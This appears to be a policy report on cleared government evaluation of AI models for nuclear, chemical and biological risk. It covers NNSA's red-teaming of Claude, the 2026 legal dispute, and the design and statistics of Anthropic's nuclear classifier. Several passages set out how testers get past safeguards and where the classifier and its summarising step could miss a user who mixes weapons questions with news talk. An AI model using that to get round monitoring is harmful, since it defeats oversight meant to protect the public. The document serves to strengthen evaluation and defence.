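| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% over five attempts |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% over five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model already was |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |

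Deloitte's specialists also questioned the model for three days. They noted substantially increased risk in some parts of the route to a weapon, along with critical errors that would have stopped many actors.

No formula combines results like these into one answer. After an internal team criticised the testers' report, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided to release Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. They said they had not determined whether the model passed the threshold.

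The US AI Safety Institute and UK AISI also jointly tested Opus 4 before release and independently assessed its catastrophic risks, including biological ones. They were due to receive a minimally redacted copy of Anthropic's capabilities report. The system card gives none of their results, so readers can't tell whether the institutes agreed with the company. The public knows even less about chemical weapons risks, for which Anthropic ran no specific tests and drew on the two institutes' analysis.

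Readers also can't tell whether anyone used classified information about biology. The US centre's remit is to conduct unclassified evaluations, so a statement that government experts tested a model for biological risk doesn't mean that a cleared review took place.

### From helping novices to replacing experts

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of a later system card, the new policy puts less weight on whether a model passes a single threshold and more on regular reports about overall risk. The company now uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. Under the definitions in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the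 development of novel weapons.

On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, and its other models from that autumn as having CB-1 capabilities. This is a precaution, because the company finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. It never resolved its doubt about Opus 4, and instead made the precaution standard. A cleared review that confirmed the CB-1 finding would change little, and one that contradicted it could only justify looser safeguards.

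CB-2 is now the harder level to judge. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In July Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2 because it judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, again with some uncertainty.

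The published reasons come mainly from expert red-teaming. Experts found Mythos 5.1 weak at generating original ideas, making strategic judgements and calibrating its confidence in its answers. Opus 5.5, released the same month, was no better on these points. It sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made scientific errors that users from other fields didn't notice.

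Any good biologist can find faults like these. Judging whether the faults would hold back a state programme is much harder, because the programme could try the model's suggestions in its own laboratories and discard the bad ones.

Anthropic judges its smaller models largely by comparing them with stronger ones. It put Sonnet 5.5 below CB-2 because Opus 5.5 was below it, and it tested Claude Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risk with automated tests only. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake about the leading model would carry over to the others. The ranking isn't perfectly consistent, since Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about RNA. The ranking also affects safeguards. Opus 5.5 has extra limits on dual-use biology research, and Sonnet 5.5 doesn't. A cleared team with limited time should probably spend it on the strongest model.

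The automated tests may be falling behind the models. According to MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the newest automated CB-2 test known to the reviewers first appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, on 28 May 2026. Anthropic released at least three stronger models over the next four months.

In its public summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic credits the research group METR with outside tests of AI research ability but names no government tester in the chemical and biological findings. Government experts may still have contributed, but if they did, the public can't tell which conclusions they influenced.

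OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, also from September 2026, gives one determination for biology and chemistry together. On one biology test, OpenAI scored refusals in two ways, and the model fell on a different side of the indicative threshold depending on which was used. Outside testers can dispute the choice of scoring method as well as any cleared expert can if OpenAI publishes both figures, as it did here.

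### When the model does the work

Uplift trials test people who get advice from a model, but AI agents can do some of the work themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report from June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven agents on choosing and operating specialised biological tools. The agents could manage initial interactions with the tools, which could lower the expertise a malicious user needs. These initial interactions fall well short of designing a weapon, and the researchers called for targeted tests of design ability.

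Agents are already useful for legitimate design. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed protein binders against 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic does not make that kind of ability generally available in its most capable model.

A trial with novices becomes less informative as the novice contributes less. Testers can instead give an AI agent a harmless design task and have a laboratory check the product, which again needs no clearance. But someone has to choose a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one closely enough. RAND's researchers discussed a similar choice with Axios when they described safeguards that would give only legitimate scientists access to the datasets most open to misuse. Deciding which datasets those are requires some idea of what an attacker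 lacks.

### What government records add

The public record of attempts to make biological weapons is limited. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried in the 1990s with plenty of money and some trained scientists, and its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Police and intelligence services may know of other attempts that ended early. If most of those ended in failed experiments, better laboratory advice would matter more than advice on staying hidden. If most ended in arrest, advice on staying hidden would matter more, and a test built around laboratory work would not measure it.

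Cleared reviewers could tell a developer which pattern is more common, but government judgements on such matters can be poor. In 2008, for example, the National Academies criticised a US bioterrorism risk assessment.

State programmes matter more for CB-2. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly continued its own after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Part of that history is public, but governments still hold records of what these programmes tried and where they got stuck. People with access to those records could check the historical claim behind Anthropic's definition of CB-2, that rare expertise is what limits the development of novel weapons. If large programmes with many talented scientists stalled for some other reason, such as problems with production, a model could fall short of CB-2 and still remove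 the obstacle that stopped them.

Biodefence laboratories have more recent knowledge of how dangerous agents behave, which they study so that governments can prepare. Governments classify some of this work because it would reveal weaknesses in a country's defences. A reviewer who knows the classified results can grade answers that a biologist without clearance could only call plausible.

Records of old weapons programmes go out of date faster in biology than in nuclear physics. The first nuclear bombs would still work today, so the problems their designers solved remain relevant. A biological problem that a programme could not solve in the 1970s may now be routine. A cleared expert who relied on the old records could tell a developer to test for an obstacle that no longer exists.

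Cleared experts can probably contribute most by judging proxy tests. One test for Opus 4 used questions from the non-profit SecureBio about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, as a weak stand-in for designing novel weapons. Opus 4 averaged 45%, while SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%. Anthropic drew only a weak conclusion from this result because nobody knew what score would indicate danger, and it used the test mainly to check that Opus 4 had not jumped far ahead of the previous model. A cleared expert who knew which unusual ideas had mattered in a real weapons programme could say whether the questions resembled them.

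DualChem, the chemistry test from October 2026, shows how much a government can test without classified information. Its questions are private but not classified. FedScoop reports that Scale AI and the US testing centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale found that the models' assessments of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts'. The models were also no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

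The overall score doesn't show which questions a model got right. Suppose 60 of the 600 questions concern steps that actually delay a weapon-maker. A model that answered 402 questions correctly (67%) might have got all 60 of those right, or none.

A cleared chemist could mark those 60 questions and recalculate the score, which would take far less effort than writing a classified test. Only the list of marked questions would have to be secret. But the government would need to limit how many recalculated scores it shared. If Scale received one for each of the 30 or so models it tested, it could compare the scores with the models' answers and start to work out which questions were on the list.

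### Clearance in biology and in nuclear risk

A developer needs cleared experts to check whether many of its model's nuclear answers are correct. Commercial evaluators can check most biological answers themselves, and they can also measure uplift. When uncleared testers find no concerning capability, that result therefore deserves more confidence in biology than in the nuclear domain, provided the developer publishes enough detail for outsiders to find mistakes, such as an upper threshold that no model could reach.

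Cleared experts can help most with a biological trial before it starts, when researchers choose the steps to study and the people to recruit, whereas a nuclear reviewer does much of the work after the test, by grading answers. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that trial designers consult specialists on their proxies before starting, and noted that recording expectations in advance could help with interpreting the results. A few days of advice from cleared experts at that stage could be more useful than weeks of their grading later, because repeating a trial means recruiting new participants.

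How much a clearance adds also depends on the threshold. Public science covers most of what a novice would need to make a known weapon, so cleared review adds fairly little to a CB-1 finding. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams, where the relevant history is more often secret, much as it is for nuclear weapons. Anthropic has also been least sure of its findings at this level. The case for cleared biological review is therefore stronger than it was when Anthropic tested Opus 4, but it remains weaker than the case for nuclear review because outside biologists can still check most of the answers.

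## Getting a model in front of cleared experts

Cleared experts must be able to question a model to judge its answers, but no US law requires developers to give them access. A review therefore begins with an agreement with the developer, and gaps in it tend to cause problems later. NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best-documented example, although much of it is still secret.

### The agreement

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dates its formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024. In a 2025 announcement about an Energy Department event, Anthropic says that in April 2024 it became the first frontier developer to have a model evaluated in a Top Secret environment. These dates are consistent if the agreement came in February and testing began in April, but Anthropic's 2025 post about its nuclear filter dates the partnership itself to April.

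NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet. When Axios first reported the testing in November 2024, the pilot programme was due to run until February 2025, which gave NNSA time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Testing continued after the pilot, but no public list exists of the models NNSA has examined.

The Commerce Department's testing centre has agreements with more companies.

| Date | Developers | What the announcements describe |
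|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release, with joint research on risks and safeguards |
| By May 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Updated versions of the 2024 agreements |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and related research |

NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding, which usually record the parties' intentions without binding them. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the centre, then called CAISI, renegotiated both agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an interagency taskforce would let officials from across the government test models, including in classified settings.

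These arrangements allow models to be tested for nuclear risks but don't guarantee it. Cybersecurity Dive described the May agreements mainly as a check for cyber risks and said it was unclear what standards CAISI would use. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them" and wanted the centre to publish what it was testing for. NIST later removed its press release about the agreements.

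An agreement should also name the decision the review will inform. Anthropic stated in July 2026 that the thresholds in its scaling policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It assesses nuclear risk under a separate compliance framework. So if NNSA reported that a model had worrying nuclear abilities, no threshold in the scaling policy would apply. Anthropic and NNSA would need to agree beforehand which level of the compliance framework such a finding would meet, and what Anthropic would then do.

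### The version tested

A developer can give reviewers its model with or without safeguards. Testing it with safeguards shows what an ordinary user could get out of it, while testing it without them comes closer to showing what the model can do. Reviewers who receive only the version with safeguards may spend most of their time trying to get around them, which would be a poor use of scarce weapons specialists.

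It makes sense to test the unprotected version first, to find out whether it produces anything dangerous, and then repeat the worrying questions on the protected one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which the company gave the two institutes models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, and their testers started with the least protected. The testers found weaknesses in early versions of the safeguards. Anthropic patched some of these and restructured the system in response to another.

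Anthropic's public accounts don't say which versions NNSA received. Axios described the aim as making sure that Claude 3 Sonnet wasn't sharing potentially dangerous information. That sounds like a test of the product with its safeguards in place, but a reporter's summary isn't enough to confirm that.

A model version without safeguards can be less capable than the protected one. On one of the long virology tasks for Opus 4, Anthropic's final, protected versions scored higher than the versions without safeguards. Reviewers who assume that removing safeguards reveals a model's full ability could therefore underestimate it, so they should run at least some harmless technical questions on both versions.

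Choosing whether to test before or after release involves a similar compromise. Reviewers who test after release can examine the exact product, but they are too late to influence the decision to release it. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, so NNSA's first known tests apparently came after the models were public.

Reviewers who test a model before the developer decides whether to release it can influence that decision, but the developer may still be changing the model. Anthropic ran its biological uplift trial for Claude Sonnet 4 on an earlier snapshot that it thought was probably less capable than the released model. Cleared reviewers are more likely to test an outdated version, because moving a new snapshot onto a classified system takes time. Their report should identify the exact version they tested, and the developer should tell them at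 release what has changed since.

### The secure environment

The reviewers can either reach the model on the developer's own servers or run a copy inside a classified system.

Most outside testers use the developer's servers. Anthropic gives them access through its API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model, and where possible turns on a setting that prevents the content from being stored. The testers get an up-to-date model with its usual tools. But a cleared expert can't type a classified question into an ordinary commercial system, even one that doesn't store it.

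Putting a copy of the model inside a classified system solves this problem. For the NNSA work, Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. But classified networks are cut off from the public internet. A model there can't search the web as the commercial version can, and most of the developer's engineers can't log in to fix faults.

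A badly configured classified copy might also give worse answers than the public version, and a weapons physicist wouldn't necessarily notice. A simple check is to ask both a few hundred harmless science questions and compare the scores. If the classified copy does clearly worse, the reviewers should have it repaired before drawing conclusions from its poor answers about weapons.

The system must also be approved for the kind of classified information it will hold, because approval for Top Secret material doesn't automatically cover Restricted Data. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud built with AWS for Restricted Data at the Secret level. NNSA called it the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data, meaning approval for use across its laboratories, plants and sites.

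That wording doesn't rule out narrower approvals before 2026, so the Top Secret environment of 2024 may have had one. If it didn't, NNSA's experts would have had to leave out their most specific questions, and a clean result would be much weaker evidence that the model was safe. Outsiders judging a review can reasonably ask which categories of information the test system was authorised to hold, since the answer reveals nothing about weapons.

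The new cloud might save future reviewers from setting up a special environment for each test. NNSA lists engineering, simulation, data analysis and AI for scientific discovery among the cloud's uses, but doesn't mention testing commercial models. Reviewers who needed Top Secret material would have to work elsewhere.

A review could use both routes. Specialists could explore the subject with unclassified questions on the developer's servers, where the model is current and has its tools, and save the classified questions for the secure copy. They would have to be careful with the unclassified questions, because a series of them can still show the developer what the government worries about.

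### Testers, tools and time

NNSA's year of red-teaming can't be compared with the three days that Deloitte's specialists spent questioning Opus 4 about biology, because Anthropic gives neither the number of testers nor their hours. One person working half a day a week would put in only about 25 days over a year. A review should record the hours spent on each broad topic, so that readers can distinguish a topic where the team found no problems from one it barely tested.

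Few people both understand nuclear weapons and know how to get the best results from a language model. The usual remedy would be to pair a cleared weapons specialist with a cleared AI tester and have them work at the same screen. If either works alone, the review is likely to underestimate what the model can do.

Some government tests of AI models are not cleared reviews of weapons risk. In February 2025 scientists from several national laboratories tried out Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the Energy Department's "1,000 Scientist AI Jam". They tested it on problems from their own research, with tasks such as searching the literature, generating hypotheses and writing code. Many of those scientists may well have held clearances, but the event was not a cleared review of weapons risk, and Anthropic described it as going beyond security testing.

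Testers work faster if the developer tells them how the safeguards operate. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI details of its safeguard design, known vulnerabilities and content rules. It also let them see the scores assigned by its classifiers, which are AI systems that sort conversations into "concerning" and "benign". Anthropic concluded that this information let testers concentrate on high-value areas.

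A real attacker wouldn't have these advantages, so the testers' success rate may overstate how often an attacker would succeed. Helping the testers is still worthwhile when the aim is to find weaknesses. But to estimate the risk to the public, the reviewers should run a separate set of attempts without the inside information and report the two rates separately.

Anthropic kept in daily contact with CAISI and UK AISI during critical phases. Such contact is harder in a nuclear review, because someone has to check each message for classified content before it leaves the secure facility. A tester who asks whether a software fault caused an odd answer could wait days for a reply that would normally take minutes. A developer can shorten the delay by having a few engineers cleared to work inside the facility, but clearance often takes months, so the process would need to start well before the first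 test.

### Answers that may be secret

When reviewers test a model for nuclear risks, they have to treat their questions, the model's answers and their grades as classified until someone with the authority to decide has checked them. A set of answers can be classified even if no single answer is.

If reviewers had 1,000 conversations with a model and a classification officer needed ten minutes to check each one, the checking would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. A team that allows time only for testing could finish on schedule and still have nothing it can share when the developer decides whether to release the model. It would do better to keep most of the transcripts inside the system and have only a short summary cleared for sharing.

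The model itself raises fewer problems because its weights don't change when it answers questions, so testers can ask about secrets without putting them into the weights. The saved conversations have to stay on the classified system, and so would the new weights if reviewers trained the model on classified documents.

The developer also has to consider that an agency holding an unprotected copy of a leading model could use it for its own purposes or lose it to a spy. The agreement should restrict the copy to testing, limit who can access it and set a date for its deletion. These terms would not take away anything the reviewers need.

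A tester using the developer's ordinary servers may unexpectedly get an answer that looks classified. The tester should contact the Energy Department's classification staff, and shouldn't forward the answer or tell the developer that it is correct. If the servers stored the conversation, the developer may have to isolate the records without reading them. If they didn't, fewer copies exist, but the reviewers may have lost the evidence of what the model could do. The agreement should specify whom to call and which logs to keep, because neither side will want to negotiate that afterwards.

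### When the model changes

NNSA's pilot with Anthropic ended in February 2025, after reviewers had spent about ten months on the first two models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month, giving reviewers a third model to consider. By 2026 Anthropic was releasing new leading models every few months, too often for a year-long review to inform each release.

A more realistic plan combines occasional full reviews with a short retest of every leading model. The developer and the agency would agree on what triggers a full review. A large jump in general scientific ability is an obvious trigger, and a new tool that lets the model run simulations or search large document collections might be another. A change that affects only the model's tone wouldn't require a full review.

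For the short retest, reviewers can put the same questions to the old and new models and compare their answers to each one. Suppose the old model got 58 out of 100 right and the new one gets 66, with 14 newly correct answers and 6 newly wrong ones. If the two models were equally able, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time, so the higher score is weak evidence of greater ability. The cleared graders should still read the 14 newly correct answers, because one of them could matter more than the other 13.

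Reviewers can reuse a classified set of questions for longer than a public one, since the developer can't accidentally train on it. They may also benefit from keeping the same testers. Anthropic found that outside teams who worked on its systems over a long period uncovered more complex weaknesses than they could in single evaluations. But people who return to a familiar system tend to repeat what worked before, so it would be wise to add a new specialist from time to time.

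### What the developer gets back

NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", according to the Opus 4 system card, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. After a year of testing, NNSA also supplied a list of warning signs that Anthropic could use to build its nuclear classifier.

A high-level metric can be very hard to act on. If the agency reports "low concern", the executive who decides on release needs to know whether the testers used the version due for release, whether the safeguards were on and how much of the subject the tests covered. Without those facts, the executive might apply the result to a model or question that the testers didn't examine.

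The government could probably share that information without revealing any weapons knowledge. A useful report to the developer would give the exact model version and settings, the topics in very broad terms, whether the model crossed the agreed threshold, and how confident the reviewers were and why. The two sides could write a blank form before testing starts and have classification officials approve it. They would then have much less to argue about close to a release date, and the developer would find out early if the government was unwilling to answer the question that mattered.

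### The break of February 2026

A dispute over military use of Claude, unrelated to nuclear testing, threatened this work. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and refused to give way. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "immediately cease" using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security.

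A few months earlier, Anthropic had announced a partnership in the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI for science at the Energy Department's 17 laboratories. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reported that Claude was available across the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* found that the Energy Department's Idaho laboratory was trying it for coding. Other departments began removing Claude almost immediately.

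None of these reports mentions an exception for agencies that were testing Claude for danger rather than using it for their own work. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", but didn't say whether the nuclear tests would continue in the meantime.

Hegseth's announcement also threatened the arrangement that had put Claude on a classified system. He declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon hosted Anthropic's models and also sells cloud services to the military, so the ban, read literally, would have forced it to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If Amazon had chosen the Pentagon, NNSA might have had no classified system on which to run Claude, even with permission to test it.

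Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the supply-chain designation. Fortune (2026) reported that she also blocked Trump's order to the other agencies. Lin (2026) wrote that her order "restores the status quo" and didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The Energy Department published the order on its website. NNSA was presumably free to resume any testing it had stopped, but the order doesn't appear to have required it to.

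On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic in full on its constitutional claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. MeriTalk reported that the ruling permanently blocked the designation, but according to the Daily Journal, Lin denied some claims involving agencies that had taken only tentative action against the company. The Energy Department's review, as its spokesperson described it in March, sounds closer to tentative than final.

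Anthropic then lost a parallel case in Washington on 25 September, when a federal appeals court upheld a Pentagon designation by two votes to one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company petitioned on 13 October for all the court's judges to hear the case again. They hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

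The September ruling concerns the Pentagon's suppliers, and NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so the ruling doesn't by itself prevent NNSA from testing Claude. It could still make testing harder. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, with the rest due to follow that month. As the military removes Claude, reviewers may find fewer classified systems already running it, and a court victory wouldn't restore those copies.

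### Whether NNSA still tests Claude

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly since March 2026 whether the nuclear testing stopped, paused or continued, and the available evidence is mixed.

The legal obstacle to testing lasted only a few weeks, and the government kept at least one testing relationship with Anthropic. In May 2026 a government spokesperson described CAISI's partnership with the company as "ongoing". The Energy Department belongs to the interagency taskforce that tests models in classified settings, so its experts could have gained access to Claude through the taskforce without a separate NNSA agreement.

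Anthropic's July 2026 list of outside testers includes CAISI, UK AISI and METR but not NNSA. The list only gives examples, so the omission is weak evidence. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no nuclear heading either. Anyone assessing a Claude model released after February 2026 should assume that no nuclear review of it has been publicly confirmed, and ask Anthropic directly.

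The break may also have made developers more cautious about what they tell the government. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned at the time that the order would discourage companies from speaking frankly with officials about suitable uses of their technology. The same worry applies to test results. Constantin recounts that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* describes the end of the dispute, which lasted several weeks. Whatever prompted the suspension, developers now have reason to wonder whether a bad result in a voluntary test could lead to another.

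The testing bodies are exposed to politics too. Shortly before the May agreements, CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, was reportedly forced out after four days. A developer that has built trust with one group of officials could have to work with another before its next model is ready.

A better agreement could reduce some of these risks. It could keep testing legally separate from sales, so that cancelling a contract for office software wouldn't end a weapons-risk test. It could require notice before either side withdraws and let reviewers finish any test under way. It could settle who keeps the transcripts and questions if the relationship ends, since a new team without them would have to start again. The updated CAISI agreements may contain terms like these, but none appear in the public announcements.

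## Turning classified findings into safeguards

After its year of red-teaming, NNSA had to tell the Anthropic staff who build Claude's filters what to watch for without revealing the classified information that explained why it was concerning.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for nuclear-related conversations that resulted from a security-cleared government review. It is the best-documented case of such a review leading to a working safeguard in a commercial model.

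### What NNSA could pass on

NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to use it, presumably as controlled unclassified information, the US government's label for material that isn't secret but that recipients can't share freely. Neither side has published the list.

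An indicator can be much less sensitive than the knowledge behind it. A cleared expert who says only that questions on a subject are worrying reveals what the government cares about, but doesn't confirm any answer. Even that can reveal too much if the subject is narrow enough. Broad indicators are safer to share, but they also match more innocent conversations, so secrecy tends to increase false alarms.

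The U.S. Department of Energy publishes a similar list for a different purpose. Its booklet *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026) helps government staff notice when a document might contain nuclear secrets. It gives subject areas and key words, and warns that it "will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified". Staff who find a match send the document to the department, where specialists decide whether it is classified. The booklet can be broad, and even public, because those specialists correct its false alarms.

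In its public account, Anthropic doesn't mention a way to send a doubtful conversation back to NNSA, and user privacy would make this hard to set up. NNSA's list therefore had to be good enough for people without clearances to apply on their own.

The indicators describe what users ask and don't depend on what Claude knows, so they would still be useful if Heidy Khlaaf is right that a model may show no risk in testing merely because it lacked the relevant data.

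### Building the classifier

Anthropic and NNSA worked in roughly this order:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year.
2. NNSA used what they learned to write the indicator list, and also gave Anthropic some example prompts.
3. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams built a classifier from the list.
4. Anthropic used NNSA's examples to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label.
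5. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
6. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic revised the system in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.
7. Anthropic put the classifier to work on a percentage of Claude's traffic.

The synthetic prompts solved a problem for both sides, since NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic said bridging this gap was harder than the technical work. There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

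It isn't clear how independent the final test was. Anthropic describes the synthetic prompts as test cases, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the company used them both to train the classifier and to test it. Even if Anthropic used them only for testing, its engineers revised the system after seeing the results. If they then measured the final version on the same prompts, the score would overstate how well it handles new ones. The usual remedy is to hold back a fresh set of prompts for the final test, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this.

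### What the test scores imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and that 96.2% of its labels were correct. The classifier missed the other 5.2% of concerning prompts. Axios first reported this figure as the share of benign conversations mislabelled as harmful, and later corrected the error.

Anthropic didn't say how many prompts were benign, but the three percentages are enough to work it out. If *c* is the share of prompts that were concerning, the classifier got 94.8% of that share right and all of the rest:

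0.948*c* + (1 − *c*) = 0.962

This gives *c* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%, though rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere from 71% to 75%. Out of 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and about 80 were benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the concerning ones.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). The test therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate is below about 3.7%. This is weak evidence for Anthropic's statement that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning".

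The detection rate estimate is more precise because it is based on more prompts. About 220 concerning prompts give a 95% interval of roughly 91% to 97%. Both calculations assume that the prompts are a random sample of the conversations the classifier will encounter, but synthetic prompts are not. Prompts generated from a small set of examples may also resemble one another, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

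The overall accuracy of 96%, which most of the coverage led with, is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that labelled every prompt concerning would have scored 73% on this test, because 73% of the test prompts were concerning. Real traffic is almost entirely benign, so a classifier that labelled everything benign would score nearly 100% on it without detecting a single concerning prompt.

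### When concerning conversations are rare

A hypothetical example shows why the false-positive rate matters so much. Suppose Claude's users have a million conversations on nuclear subjects, 100 of which are concerning. The classifier catches 95 of those, in line with its test score. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag at different false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are genuine |
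|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.3% |

If a share *b* of conversations is concerning, and the classifier flags a fraction *d* of those and a fraction *f* of the others, the share of flags that are correct is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, *f* affects this share far more than *d* does.

If a person needed five minutes to check each flag, reviewing the flags in the 0.1% row would take about 90 hours. Reviewing those in the 3.7% row would take about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half for one full-time employee. The published test can't distinguish these cases, because even a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would have about a 45% chance of making no errors on 80 benign prompts.

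To show with a test that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to run about 3,000 benign prompts without an error. It could estimate the rate more easily from its own logs. Nearly all real conversations are benign, so the share that the classifier flags is close to its false-positive rate. The company has said only that the classifier "still performed well" on real conversations. The flag rate would be more informative than the accuracy figure, and it's hard to see how publishing it would help anyone build a weapon.

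Missed conversations are much harder to count. In the example, the classifier misses 5 conversations out of a million. If Anthropic's staff read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random, they would most likely find none of those 5. Anthropic therefore has to estimate the number of missed conversations from tests, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the test prompts resemble what a real offender would write.

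As further evidence, Anthropic reports that some of its own red-teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, entered deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier caught the prompts. This evidence is stronger because the testers weren't trying to make the classifier look good. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were, and a deliberately concerning prompt is presumably easier to catch than one from someone hiding their purpose.

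### False alarms during a crisis

The classifier made mistakes on real traffic that it hadn't made in the test. Events in the Middle East, presumably the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, had put nuclear weapons in the news. People asked Claude about the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of those conversations as concerning.

Anthropic corrected these errors in a second step, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A question about enrichment can look suspicious on its own, but much less so beside similar questions about that week's news. With this context, the system correctly classified the conversations as harmless discussion of current events.

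This sort of false alarm is hard to manage because it comes in bursts. A classifier that produces a manageable number of flags in an ordinary month could produce many times more during a crisis, when a government may most want to know about a genuine threat.

A second step can make a mediocre classifier useful. In the 0.1% row of the table, the classifier produces 95 genuine flags and 1,000 false alarms. If the second step cleared 95% of the false alarms but wrongly cleared 5% of the genuine flags, Anthropic's staff would be left with about 90 genuine cases and 50 false ones, which a small team could read carefully. The second step can't recover the 5 conversations that the classifier missed. A developer that trusts its second step should therefore set the classifier to flag more readily and accept the extra false alarms.

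Anthropic hasn't published error rates for the second step or said whether NNSA checked it. It describes the agency's check as covering the classifier's labels. Someone who mixed weapons questions with talk about the news might be treated as leniently as an ordinary reader. The system that writes the summary may also fail to identify details that would alarm a weapons expert and leave them out, and the staff who read the summary may not know which details those are.

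How much a false alarm harms a user depends on what the flag does. A student asking about nuclear engineering coursework loses some privacy if the flag only sends the conversation for review, and loses the answer too if it blocks the reply. Anthropic describes the nuclear classifier as monitoring traffic but doesn't say whether a flag stops Claude from replying.

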